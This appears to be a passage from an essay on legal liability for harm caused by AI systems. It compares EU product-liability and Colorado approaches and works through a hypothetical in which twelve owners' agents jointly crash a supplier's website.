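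A third approach, used in the European Union, treats the system as a product. Nguyen and colleagues quote a 1944 opinion by Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California, who argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. By this reasoning, the loss should fall on whoever can best afford it, whereas the comparison with an employee assigns it to whoever controls the system. Both are usually the company behind the AI system, but they can be different companies when a small one deploys a large one's model.

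Nguyen and colleagues would let those two companies divide liability by contract, since both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. Colorado's legislators trusted such contracts less, at least in discrimination cases. Colorado's approach seems safer when one developer supplies thousands of small businesses that have to accept its terms.

### When the agents have different owners

These proposals mostly concern one AI system and the people around it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers agents that pursue long, open-ended goals, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user can't list every method the agent should avoid and may not know what it is doing, and the agent might hand some of the work to other agents. Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling someone who acts for you, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement,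 may not work on agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. He calls for new technical and legal systems to make agents' activities visible and support liability for harm.

Liability is harder to assign when the agents belong to different people. Suppose twelve owners each give an agent Kolt's task, and all twelve agents place large orders with the same small supplier on the same morning. The orders crash the supplier's website, and the supplier loses a day's sales. Any ten of the orders would have crashed the website. We can only infer how the existing rules would apply to this case.

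Treating each agent as its owner's employee would identify twelve people who might have to pay, but it wouldn't show that any of them had done something wrong. No single order passes the but-for test, because the website would have crashed even if that order had not been placed. A company that loses sales has no claim under the European directive, which compensates only individual people, and an agent that places an ordinary order may not be defective. Colorado's act doesn't apply, because nobody has suffered discrimination.

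If a court held the owners liable, either the supplier or an owner who had paid for everyone would have to find the other owners. That would require a record of which agent placed each order and who owned that agent, so Kolt's call for visibility matters as much here as the choice of rule. The supplier might also have been able to prevent the crash more cheaply than anyone else, by limiting how many orders its website accepted at once. A rule that always charged the agents' owners would give the supplier less reason to set such a limit.
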